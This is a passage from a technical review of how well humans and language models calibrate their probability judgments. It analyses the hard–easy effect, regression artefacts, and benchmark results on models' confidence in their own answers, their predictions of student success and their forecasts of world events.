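Brenner and colleagues tested the case-based model in a simulated stock market. In the first experiment, business students saw a bar graph of a company's domestic and foreign sales and costs. Some judged the probability that its share price would rise, and others set a selling price for a certificate worth $10 if it did. They learned the outcome after each of 100 companies, and their pay depended on their judgments. Prices rose for 30% of the companies in some conditions and 70% in others. Separately, the researchers varied how well the sales and cost figures predicted the outcome, with a correlation of 0.49 or 0.65.

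The students who judged probabilities gave an average of 37.5% in the 30% market and 56.5% in the 70% market. They made little use of the difference between the markets when judging a single company, although they had noticed it. When asked at the end how many of the 100 companies had risen, they answered 34 and 76 on average.

To measure this, the researchers fitted a line predicting the log-odds of each student's judgments, including the prices, from the evidence. The line's intercept was 0.46 higher in the 70% market, but Bayes' rule required a difference of 1.77. Its slope was 0.60 with weak evidence and 0.64 with strong evidence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ideal slopes were 0.69 and 0.89. So the students made about a quarter of the necessary adjustment for the outcome rate and no clear adjustment for the quality of the evidence. In a second experiment with three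 times as many paid trials, the researchers found no improvement with practice.

Across the experiments, judgments were generally too high when rises were rare and too low when rises were common. They were also too extreme, especially when the evidence was weak. The one condition with quite good calibration combined buying prices, strong evidence and a low outcome rate. Brenner and colleagues explain that a case-based judge is well calibrated when conditions happen to suit the judge's habits, so good calibration on one test is weak evidence of good judgment.

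The formula for b doesn't account for all of the overextremity. In the first experiment, the average slopes were below the ideal ones, which would make b greater than 1, so something else must have flattened the calibration curves. Random scatter in the individual judgments is a likely cause, and the formula leaves it out.

Experienced professionals make the same errors. Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, followed up 559 new product ideas that experts at a Canadian innovation centre had assessed on 37 features. The experts ranked the ideas well by their chance of reaching the market, but their forecasts showed both overprediction and overextremity. The case-based model predicts this combination when successes are rare and hard to foresee.

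### The hard–easy effect in language models

When a model states its confidence in its own answers, the outcome rate B is the model's accuracy, so a hard test is one with a low B. A judge who ignores B will be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect. In a 1977 study of two-option questions, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people were overconfident when they got fewer than about 75% right and underconfident when they got more right.

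Michael and colleagues tested 11 language models from 2024 and 2025 for the effect, and registered their analysis plan in advance. The overall mean gap of nine points combines six very different question sets. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law-school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% correct, and when judging ready-made answers, about half of which were true. All except the small Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident on the easier science trivia and reading-comprehension questions. With more logic puzzles and fewer trivia questions, the same models would have had a larger overall gap. The puzzles had little weight in that gap because the researchers kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of 230.

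These sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. The researchers therefore built a sixth set, LifeEval, in which they could vary the difficulty directly. A model learns a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the true probability for any guess g and radius r:

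probability of success = Σ Sᵢqᵢ, summed over ages i from g − r to g + r.

Here Sᵢ is the chance of surviving to age i, given the person's sex and current age, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The score is a probability, so a model can't do well or badly by luck. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the highest score any guess could get.

On the hardest questions, with a radius of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%, so they were overconfident by 24.6 points. On the easiest, with a radius of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by 11.5 points. A model can't see the outcome rate of a whole test, but the radius is written in the question, so the models could have taken it fully into account.

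Michael and colleagues compared five models marketed as reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, with six chat models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3. They asked all eleven models to reason step by step on this task.

| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average true probability of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
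| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 points | 0.73 points |
| Replies that were multiples of 5% | 61% | 91% |

The two groups guessed about equally well, so the difference is in their confidence. The fifth row measures the hard–easy effect, which would be near 0 for a model whose confidence fell as fast as its chance of success and near 1 for a model whose confidence did not change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. Its confidence averaged 80% and barely changed with the difficulty of the question. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.05.

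The comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the improvement, because the reasoning models were also mostly larger or newer. The groups also overlap, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, had a smaller hard–easy effect (0.19) than the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 4 (0.33). The models' training data may also have included the life tables, although that should have raised their accuracy as well as their confidence.

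### Two ways to group the same replies

The LifeEval averages seem to contradict the usual finding that overconfident judges are overextreme. On a calibration graph, the one-year and 20-year questions would be points at (34.2%, 9.6%) and (80.5%, 92.0%). The line through them has a slope of about 2.3 in log-odds, which looks like underextremity, as if the models' probabilities should have been more extreme.

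This slope comes from grouping replies by difficulty and averaging the stated probabilities at each level, whereas b comes from grouping replies by stated probability. If the replies contain random error, the two procedures can give opposite results.

In an invented example, 200 statements each have a 20% chance of being true and another 200 each have an 80% chance. A model states the right chance three times out of four and otherwise states the other one.

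| | Model states 20% | Model states 80% | Average stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real chance 20% | 150 statements | 50 statements | 35% |
| Real chance 80% | 50 statements | 150 statements | 65% |
| Share that comes true | 35% | 65% | |

The model looks too cautious in the rows, where statements with a real chance of 80% receive an average probability of 65%. It looks too extreme in the columns, because statements it rates at 80% come true only 65% of the time. The slope in log-odds is 2.24 when we group by real chance and 0.45 when we group by stated probability, and only the second slope is b. The mean gap is zero with either grouping.

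Both results are examples of regression to the mean. When two quantities are imperfectly related, cases that are extreme on one are, on average, less extreme on the other. The model may rate a statement at 80% because of good evidence or because of an error, and the errors move the share of these statements that are true towards the middle. When we select statements by their real chance of being true instead, the errors move the model's average rating towards the middle.

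Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used this effect to explain a contradiction in psychology. Researchers who studied how people revise their opinions compared average judgments with known probabilities and found people too cautious, while those who studied calibration compared success rates with stated probabilities and found people overconfident. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data. They then reproduced the pattern with a model that adds random error to a person's true judgment.

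Budescu and Johnson distinguish two kinds of calibration along the same lines. The usual kind, which b measures, groups events by their stated probability. The other kind groups events by their real probability, so events with a real probability of, say, 70% should have stated probabilities that average 70%. This is usually hard to check, because nobody knows the real probability of a single event, but Budescu and Johnson estimated it for the basketball throws described in the previous section. Among throws with the same stated confidence, overconfidence increased with distance. But when they compared confidence with each throw's estimated chance of success, overestimation decreased with distance for throws from the side of the court.

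The two slopes differ more when the correlation between stated probability and real chance is weaker. For straight lines fitted on the percentage scale, the slope from grouping by stated probability, divided by the slope from grouping by real chance, equals the squared correlation. The invented model has a correlation of 0.5 and slopes of 0.5 and 2. In LifeEval, the average chat model has a correlation of 0.48, so grouping by difficulty could make its line more than four times as steep as its calibration line. For the reasoning models, which have a correlation of 0.94, the two lines would nearly coincide. The slope of 2.3 comes from averages over all 11 models, so it shows that their confidence responded too little to difficulty, but not whether any of them was overextreme or underextreme.

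### Statistical artefact or real bias?

If random error alone can produce these patterns, the hard–easy effect may not be evidence about judgment. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) argued this for two-option questions in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, and attributed the effect to three statistical problems.

On a 50–100% scale, people who get half the questions right can't have an average confidence below their accuracy, and people who get them all right can't have one above it. Random errors near either end of the scale can therefore push average confidence in only one direction.

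Another problem is that accuracy appears twice in the analysis, as the measure of difficulty and as part of the mean gap. Suppose someone is 75% confident on each of four tests and would get 75% right in the long run, but by luck gets 80, 70, 80 and 70%. The mean gaps are then −5, +5, −5 and +5 points. The "hard" tests show overconfidence and the "easy" ones underconfidence, although all four are equally difficult.

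The third problem is regression to the mean. Juslin and colleagues distinguish regression caused by measurement error from regression that would remain even if every test were infinitely long. They accept that the second kind is a more genuine effect, but doubt that it reflects biased thinking.

They also reviewed 130 sets of results. Researchers had picked the questions in 95 of these and drawn them at random from a defined population, such as all countries, in the other 35. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% on the picked questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points in the first group and 1 point in the second. Researchers who pick questions apparently favour surprising ones. Difficulty explained only part of the difference. Among hard tests matched at 65% correct, overconfidence was 10 points with picked questions and 5 with random ones.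 In their own data, the mean gap between confidence and accuracy fell by 0.63 points for each extra point of accuracy. After they corrected for the ends of the scale and the double use of accuracy, the figure was 0.20, with a margin of error of 0.27.

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, goes further and proves that the effect is almost unavoidable. Across a series of tests,

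covariance of accuracy and mean gap = covariance of accuracy and confidence − variance of accuracy.

Overconfidence tends to fall as accuracy rises, which is the hard–easy effect, whenever average confidence varies less between tests than accuracy does. Even someone who states the right probability for every question will show the effect, because luck changes their accuracy but not their confidence. Merkle concludes that finding the effect can't support one theory of confidence over another.

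The size of the effect is still informative. Luck matters less as tests get longer, so a perfectly calibrated judge would show almost no hard–easy effect between two long tests of truly different difficulty. LifeEval avoids the problem of luck by scoring guesses with actuarial probabilities, and its confidence scale runs from 0 to 100%. A 25-point gap on the hardest questions is also much too large for rounding to explain. Michael and colleagues favour regression to the mean as the simplest explanation, since confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. That may be right for some of the models, but Claude Haiku 3's confidence was nearly the same at every level of difficulty. Whatever we call this, it is a defect, because the model failed to respond to a number in the question.

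Researchers who think the bias is real have replied to the claim that it is an artefact. Harvey (1997) objects that supporters of the artefact account use "overconfidence" for a different phenomenon from the one psychologists had set out to explain. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, point out that the mean gap between confidence and accuracy is the same however the data are grouped. They argue that if one data set looks both overconfident and underconfident, the researcher has used an unsuitable measure, such as the slope of a regression line. They also cite experiments in which people were still overconfident when the questions were sampled at random. When people judged which of two randomly chosen US states had more inhabitants, they were 75% confident and 68% correct.

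Juslin and colleagues answer that such results come from hard questions, where overconfidence is expected anyway because of the statistical problems. Among studies with randomly drawn questions, they found none with both accuracy above 75% and significant overconfidence.

Better evidence of bias comes from experiments that change people's confidence without changing the evidence. In *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017) asked 75 basketball fans about coming games. When the question mentioned only one game between Chicago and Detroit, the fans gave Chicago a 72% chance on average. When it also listed two other games between the same teams, they gave Chicago 63% for the same game, a difference that random error alone would not predict. The paper's explanation is that people make more extreme judgments when an outcome seems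 knowable than when it seems random, and that a list of similar games draws attention to chance.

The objection to slopes applies to b. A value below 1 may mean that a model consistently exaggerates, that its replies contain random error, or both. The cause matters to a developer but not to someone who acts on the stated number. Averaging several replies to the same question removes error that varies from one reply to the next, so if b rises towards 1 after averaging, that error was part of the problem. The improvement may be small for models that give nearly the same reply each time, as GPT-6.1 Sol did in Jhang's study. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that a model repeats every time it answers a question.

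### Designing and reporting the test

A report of a and b should always include the outcome rate. A reader can then adjust the intercept for a different setting:

new a = old a + log-odds of the new outcome rate − log-odds of the old one.

In the previous section's invented data, 72% of the "90%" statements came true. If only 10% of hypotheses are true where people use that model, a becomes −2.27 and only 28% of those statements would come true. The adjustment assumes that the true hypotheses people give the model resemble the true ones in the test, and likewise for the false ones. It can't correct for a change in slope caused by weaker evidence than in the test.

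Different models should judge the same hypotheses. The outcome rate and the available evidence are then the same for every model, so differences in a and b beyond sampling error must come from the models. When models instead state confidence in their own answers, the outcome rate can differ between them even if the questions are identical. A model that gets 90% right has effectively taken an easier test than one that gets 60% right, and the hard–easy effect alone could make it look less overconfident. Giving every model the same ready-made answers to judge, as Michael and colleagues did in one of their sets, avoids this problem.

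If an evaluator keeps only questions that earlier models got wrong, accuracy will fall, but confidence may not. The model will then look overconfident for the reason Juslin and colleagues identified in tests of people. Random sampling from a defined population, such as all drug–gene pairs in a database, avoids this selection, but the evaluator still has to report how difficult the sample was.

It also helps to vary the outcome rate and the difficulty deliberately. If the model judged each hypothesis separately, the evaluator can change the outcome rate by drawing samples from the existing replies so that 30, 50 or 70% of the hypotheses are true, then refitting the line to each sample. The intercept should move by about 0.85 in each direction from its value at 50%, and the slope should stay roughly the same. Together, the three fits show how much of the apparent overprediction depends on the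 proportion of true hypotheses.

Varying the difficulty requires new questions, ideally ones that differ in a single measurable way, like the radius in LifeEval. The evaluator can then fit a and b at each level and see whether the model's confidence adjusts to the difficulty. The model's own difficulty ratings are a poor substitute for such a measure. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, models correctly rated the hardest tasks as hard, but their ratings of the other tasks were barely related to how often they succeeded.

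## What tests of language models show about each error

Published tests of language models rarely report *a* or *b*. Most give an ECE or a Brier score, which don't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, or a mean gap, which combines the two errors. But many papers print correlations, test statistics or accuracies that often allow a rough estimate of one or both errors.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

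ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 private four-option questions, three times each. The questions cover spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model chose an answer and stated the probability that it was correct.

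The benchmark ranks models by Brier score, where lower is better, and compares them with a baseline of 0.1875, the score of a guesser who is right 25% of the time and always says 25%. Five of the 15 models did worse than this baseline. But the baseline is misleading for models that are right more often than the guesser. A model with accuracy A that states A for every answer scores A(1 − A), which is 0.220 at an accuracy of 67%, worse than the baseline. The table adds this figure for some of the models and for one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question.

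| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score if confidence always equalled accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
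| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.1 did worse than the benchmark's baseline, but better than it would have by stating the same confidence for every answer. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did clearly worse than they would have with a constant confidence. Of the two leading models, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43% lower (better) than it would have with a constant confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28% lower, so more of Gemini's performance comes from answering correctly.

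None of these columns shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues also plot the mean gap between confidence and accuracy for each type of question. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types. Its underconfidence averages at most about 7 points, because the overall gap can't be larger than the ECE. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial questions and book words.

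Flash-Lite's curve is the only one in the benchmark that gives much information about b. Its stated probabilities cluster near 25% and between 80 and 100%, and the curve is nearly flat. If it were exactly flat, b would be 0 and a would equal the log-odds of the model's accuracy, which is +0.21. Flash-Lite, the worst-calibrated model in the test, would then be as overextreme as a model can be without giving higher probabilities to answers that are less likely to be correct, and its intercept would show no overprediction. Its average confidence is too high because so many of its stated probabilities fall in the upper cluster.

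On the unknowable questions, the stronger models usually wrote 25% but were right far more often than that. The prompt had defined 25 as random guessing, so the models may have written it to mean "I don't know". These answers raise the low end of the curve and would reduce a fitted b, even for a model that is well calibrated everywhere else.

### A regression of accuracy on confidence

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) fitted a line to their results in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions by applying rules of logic to facts from Wikidata, so that models would have to reason instead of recalling an answer. Five models, all now old, answered each question and stated the probability that their answer was right. A group of 545 people answered questions from a subset of 2,000.

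The fitted line is on the percentage scale, so its slope is not b. For a small change in confidence, the slope in log-odds is

percentage slope × p(1 − p)/(r(1 − r)),

where p is the stated confidence and r the accuracy at that confidence. For GPT-4o, with an average confidence of 94% and an accuracy of 63%, this gives 2.57 × 0.056/0.233, or about 0.6. The last column applies the same conversion to the others.

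| | Average confidence | Accuracy | Slope, percentage scale | Accuracy at "100%" | Slope in log-odds at average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 35% | 1.36 | 43% | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 63% | 2.57 | 80% | 0.6 |
| OpenAI o1 | 95% | 73% | 2.77 | 86% | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 63% | 1.46 | 83% | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94% | 61% | 0.67 | 65% | 0.2 |
| People | 70% | 66% | 0.52 | 81% | 0.5 |

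The two slope columns suggest opposite errors. GPT-4o's percentage slope of 2.57 means that its accuracy falls by 26 points when its confidence falls by 10. A line that steep looks underextreme on a calibration graph, but in log-odds the slope at the model's average confidence is below 1, which looks overextreme. Sun and colleagues interpret the steep percentage slope as a Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know least about a subject to overrate themselves most, because the model's bias grows as its confidence falls.

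Neither reading is reliable. GPT-4o's line implies a log-odds slope of about 1.3 between 80 and 90% and 0.3 between 95 and 99%, so a single value of b would describe it badly. Most of the replies also lie within a few points of 94%, and the same bunching made Models A and B indistinguishable. The regression does show a large positive mean gap, from 22 points for o1 to 59 for GPT-3.5. It also shows that stated certainty is unreliable, since "100%" corresponded to 80% accuracy for GPT-4o.

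GPT-3.5 answered only 35% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Random guessing would get about 50%, so the model must have erred systematically. The pooled analysis can't show in which direction, but every question began "Is it true that…", so anyone with the raw replies could put them back on the full scale and fit both a and b.

Seeing a model's answers also made people more overconfident. In a second experiment, participants could revise their answers after seeing a model's answer. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 points and their overconfidence by 4.2 points more than in a control group. When they also saw the model's stated confidence, their overconfidence rose by 7.6 points, without a significant further gain in accuracy.

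### Predicting whether a student will succeed

A model that predicts someone else's performance has no answer of its own to favor. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) used records of ten students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. For each of 630 steps, GPT-4.1 gave the probability that the student would get it right. In one condition it saw only the student's previous remark. In the other it also saw the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback.

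| | Previous remark only | Extended context |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated probability | 68.8% | 83.2% |
| Steps the students got right | 36% | 36% |
| Mean gap | +32.5 points | +46.8 points |
| AUROC | 0.528 | 0.572 |
| Rise in success per 10 points of stated probability | 0.7 points | 3 points |

The paper does not report the last row, but it can be calculated from the paper's correlations and t statistics. The t statistic for the mean gap gives the spread of the stated probabilities, and the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads gives the slope. After conversion to log-odds, b is roughly 0.1 and a is roughly −0.6 with the short context, and b is roughly 0.2 and a is roughly −0.8 with the long one.

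Taken at face value, a and b show both errors in GPT-4.1's probabilities, but a is hard to interpret when b is this close to zero. If a model's probabilities carry no information, a equals the log-odds of the outcome rate, whatever probabilities the model states. The outcome rate here was 36%, which is −0.56 in log-odds. If students had got half the steps right, a would be close to zero with the short context, but the average stated probability of 69% would still be 19 points too high. The mean gap is therefore better evidence here that the model overestimated how often students would get steps right.

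Random variation between replies explains little of GPT-4.1's error. Its probabilities correlated at about 0.77 across repeated runs, so they were wrong in similar ways each time, and averaging them would not have helped much.

Asking for a number seems to have made the overprediction worse. When Borchers and colleagues asked for a plain prediction of right or wrong, GPT-4.1 predicted success for 42% of steps with the short context, only 6 percentage points above the actual rate. With the extended context, the excess was 20 points. The small open model WizardLM-2 7B also overestimated the students in every condition, but with the short context its yes-or-no predictions were further off than its probabilities. The study covered only ten students in one subject, too few to show how large the bias is elsewhere.

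In the biology test by Igoe and colleagues, two newer models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, ranked the hypotheses fairly well but did not score significantly better than a constant 50%. Their probabilities must have been too extreme, shifted in one direction, or both. Underextremity alone can't explain the result, because a probability that is too close to 50% but on the correct side of it is still closer to the true rate than 50% is, so it improves the score.

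### Forecasts of world events

Questions such as "Will the union declare a strike by 31 December?" also designate a hypothesis. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, built BTF-2, a set of 1,417 such questions about events in late 2025. Four models worked as agents, searching and reading a frozen collection of web pages before giving a probability. The researchers then split each Brier score into parts:

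Brier score = calibration error − refinement + B(1 − B).

The calibration error is the average squared distance between stated probabilities and observed rates. Its square root gives a typical distance in percentage points, and the mean gap can't be larger than that. Refinement measures how much the observed rates differ between groups of forecasts, so higher is better. B is the outcome rate.

| Agent | Brier score | Calibration error | Typical distance | Refinement |
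|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 7 points | 0.073 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 11 points | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 10 points | 0.057 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 5 points | 0.039 |

These errors are small compared with the 33- and 47-point errors in the student test. Grok had the best calibration but the worst accuracy, because its forecasts distinguished least between the outcomes.

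The models were less well calibrated when they received ready-made research summaries and could not search. Claude Opus 4.6's typical distance rose from 7 to 12 points and GPT-5.4's from 10 to 16. The prompt also differed, so the summaries may not be the only reason.

The paper's only description of the direction of the errors is that the agents' calibration curves "sag", like those of human forecasters on prediction sites. If the curves sag below the diagonal along their whole length, the agents overpredicted. The paper graphs the curves but doesn't give the rates and counts behind them, so a and b remain unknown.

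Liptay and colleagues also built a stronger forecaster that combined several methods, including averaging repeated runs and correcting forecasts with past calibration curves. Its typical distance was about 4 points, and its calibration curve stayed close to the diagonal. They warn that the forecaster may have been overfitted to these questions.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested models of autumn 2026 on 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026, 62% of which resolved "yes". The agents could search only material published before that date. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had similar Brier scores, about 0.173 and 0.181, but their ECEs were 0.058 and 0.110. With 287 questions in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of around 0.05 by chance. GPT-6 Astra is therefore hard to tell from a calibrated forecaster on this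 test. Claude Opus 5.5 has a real calibration error, but its direction is unknown.

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models only the wording of 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search. On events after mid-2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a little better than the 0.216 of a constant forecast at the outcome rate. Claude Opus had a calibration error of 0.012, or 11 points, on these events. On events from before 2025, which its training data could have covered, Opus was better at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't (refinement of 0.048 against 0.034), but its probabilities were further off, with a calibration error of 0.023.

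The Claude models also tended to err on the same recent questions. The correlation between their squared errors averaged 0.75, which Li and colleagues attribute to shared hedging. Hedging is not the same as underextremity, because a forecaster with little information should stay near the outcome rate, and b is 1 if it stays as near as the information warrants.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports much larger errors. It used 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and found every model overconfident, with ECEs from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort. It reports overconfidence for claims above 70, 80 and 90%, where overprediction and overextremity look alike.

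*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found better results for football forecasts. It asked seven model versions for the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win, and the curves broadly followed the diagonal with "no consistent bias". But the researchers averaged the seven models' probabilities first, which weakens the evidence because averaging removes random error and lets opposite biases cancel. Because the three probabilities add up to 100%, pooling the outcomes also gives a mean gap of zero, however strongly a model favours home teams. A separate curve for each outcome would reveal such a preference.

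### Do forecasters lean towards "no" or towards the middle?

Some forecasters suspect that the models are too cautious. This could mean that the models' probabilities are too low, which is underprediction, or too close to 50%, which is underextremity.

The best-known examples come from an audit of BTF-2, in which expert forecasters reviewed 130 of the Claude Opus 4.6 agent's worst forecasts and found significant reasoning errors in 24. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes four of the audited cases, in which the agent found the right evidence and then discounted it.

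| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1.3 million ballots in New York's mayoral election | 25% | Yes, over 2 million |
| UN Security Council adopts a ceasefire resolution by the end of 2025 | 8% | Yes |
| US or Venezuela confirms direct contact by the end of 2025 | 10% | Yes |
| Argentine peso falls by at least 8% by the end of 2025 | 85% | No, about 5% |

In the first case, the agent multiplied the 1.1 million primary votes by the historical ratio of 1.22, which gives 1.34 million, just above the threshold. It then called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and forecast 25%.

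The cases can't show how common this is, because the auditors looked only at forecasts that had gone badly. An 8% forecast looks too low whenever the event happens, and the event will happen after about one in twelve of a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 8% forecasts.

"Underconfident" is also an odd name for these four forecasts. A forecast of 8%, for example, expresses high confidence that the event won't happen. Three of the forecasts put the probability below 50%, and the peso forecast put it above. Each would have scored better if it had been closer to 50%, so if they were typical, the remedy would be to make forecasts less extreme.

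Other evidence suggests that models put too much probability on "yes". The sag in BTF-2 is one sign. Another comes from the benchmark's successor, which FutureSearch, the company behind BTF-2, ran with 2,015 yes-or-no questions in the summer of 2026. Claude Opus 5 had the best score of any single agent, and most of its largest wins over the others were correct "no" forecasts on questions with a deadline. The other agents had put too much probability on "yes", at least on those questions. These wins are also selected cases, though they come from the opposite end of the results.

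The evidence that language models state probabilities too close to 50% is mixed. *AIA Forecaster* reports an example, but *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* made its forecasts worse when it moved them away from 50% by a fixed adjustment taken from earlier forecasts. FutureSearch notes that Claude Opus 5 made fewer forecasts of at least 98% certainty than most of its rivals, which is as consistent with good calibration as with underconfidence.

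Whether a model overpredicts or underpredicts may depend on the choice of questions. The parts of the Brier score imply that BTF-2's questions split about 27 to 73 between the two outcomes. If "yes" was the rarer outcome, a forecaster who paid too little attention to the outcome rate would overpredict, which fits the sag. The questions Wang and colleagues posed for July were 62% "yes", so the same forecaster would underpredict on them. Their pipeline had earlier produced two sets for March 2026, one with 22% "yes" and one with 63%. Running the same agents on both sets and fitting *a* to each would show how much of any overprediction or underprediction comes from the model rather than the questions.

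### What could cause each error

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common ways of scoring models reward guessing. Suppose a model's best answer has probability c of being right. If a correct answer scores one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, then answering scores c points on average, which is more than abstaining scores whenever c is above zero.

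This argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but not why they write "95%" beside the answer. A model that guessed and stated 20% would still be calibrated if 20% of such guesses were right. Guessing leads to overconfidence only when combined with something else, such as stated confidence that barely changes with accuracy. In the data from Sun and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and o1 stated almost the same average confidence, although one was right twice as often as the other. If confidence stays the same while extra guesses lower accuracy, the model overpredicts the event "my answer is right". This does not bias its probabilities about students or elections in either direction.

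Training can also reward the number itself, and the form of the reward determines the error. Suppose a model earns p points for a correct answer given with confidence p, and loses p points for a wrong one. Its expected reward is

cp − (1 − c)p = (2c − 1)p,

which is highest at p = 100% whenever c is above 50%, and at p = 0 whenever c is below it. The model would learn to write nothing but 0 and 100%, which is overextremity. If human raters simply prefer answers that sound sure, the reward rises with p whatever c is, and every own-answer probability moves up. The negative Brier score avoids both problems. The expected reward is then −c(1 − p)² − (1 − c)p², which is highest at p = c.

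A good reward can't give a model information it lacks. Two of the models in the test by Wang and colleagues, JEV 1.13.0 and StartLux-Decision 27B, had special training to return calibrated probabilities. Without search, they had Brier scores of about 0.260 and 0.245, close to the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would score. Claude Opus 5.5, also without search, scored about 0.202.

Researchers disagree about the effect of post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, partly by rewarding replies that people rate highly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite earlier work showing that post-training distorts a model's internal probabilities. Schwarz suggests that pressure against overconfidence during post-training could make a model reluctant to state well-founded conclusions. Each could be true of different models, which would fit the contrast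 between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Testing either idea would require measuring a and b for the same model before and after post-training.

The evidence on longer reasoning also conflicts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* attributes GPT-5.2's poor calibration to longer reasoning, but it compares models from different companies. ffrench-Constant and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of one model, GPT-5, and found Brier scores of 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. Scores varied by about 0.01 from run to run, so the test gives some sign that very little reasoning worsens the score but no sign that more reasoning does.

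Inside the model, the results of Kumaran and colleagues suggest that stated confidence comes from a partly separate computation, which can have a bias of its own. Suppose it turns the log-odds T of the answer's real chance of being right into stated log-odds

L = h + kT.

Solving for T gives a = −h/k and b = 1/k. When k is 1, the computation adds the same amount to everything, which produces pure overprediction. When k is above 1, it exaggerates differences, which is overextremity.

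A k below 1 squeezes the stated probabilities together. If h = 2 and k = 0.5, answers with real chances of 20, 50 and 90% get stated confidences of 79, 88 and 96%. The model is overconfident on all three, but it is also underextreme, because b is 2. This may partly explain why some models write "90%" or "95%" beside almost everything. A correction for overextremity would pull these probabilities towards 50% and closer together, but they need to move down and further apart. Random error lowers b, so a fitted slope may not show the squeeze.

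### Which error the evidence supports

| Task | Level | Extremity |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers, most models tested | Too high, often by more than 20 points in older models | Unclear, since replies bunch near the top |
| Own answers, Claude Opus 4.6 | Slightly too low | Not reported |
| Own answers, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Too high on average, but not in the intercept | Severely overextreme |
| A student's next step, GPT-4.1 | Too high by 33 to 47 points | Severely overextreme, b about 0.1 to 0.2 |
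| World events, agents of early 2026 | Probably somewhat too high for "yes" | Not reported |
| World events, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | Not reported | Not reported |

The evidence for overprediction is strongest in the probabilities models state for their own answers. The experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues supports this more strongly than the mean gaps do. In that experiment, the probabilities of the four options added up to more than overextremity alone could produce. Those totals came from open models, and the strongest commercial models may now overpredict less.

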